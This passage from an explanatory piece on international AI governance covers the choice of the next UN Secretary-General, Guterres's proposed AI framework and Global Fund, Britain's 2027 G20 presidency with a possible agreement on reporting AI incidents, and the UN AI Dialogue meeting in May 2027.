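A candidate for Secretary-General needs nine votes in the Security Council and no veto from a permanent member. If the Council misses the deadline, a caretaker may have to run the UN. The next Secretary-General will inherit Guterres's plan for a framework and his proposed Global Fund for AI, which Hickok and colleagues list among the initiatives he announced in July. Substantial funding could help persuade poorer countries to accept common rules, as it did with the rules to protect the ozone layer.

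Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China and most of the larger countries that might join a coalition, but it works by consensus and its decisions aren't binding. When Britain hosted the G20 leaders in London in April 2009, during the financial crisis, they agreed to create the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's banks. Britain has one of the most experienced AI testing institutes and was not among the first to sign the Call for Control, so the United States may find it easier to work with than Finland or Norway. A G20 agreement to report serious AI incidents would be a much better sign than another declaration about AI and economic growth.

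The UN AI Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027. The most useful result it could realistically achieve would be a shared definition of an AI incident and a promise to report incidents that cross borders. American participation would also matter, because in February the United States called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It would matter far more if Washington or Beijing offered to open its own data centres if the other did the same, but neither has suggested that it plans to.
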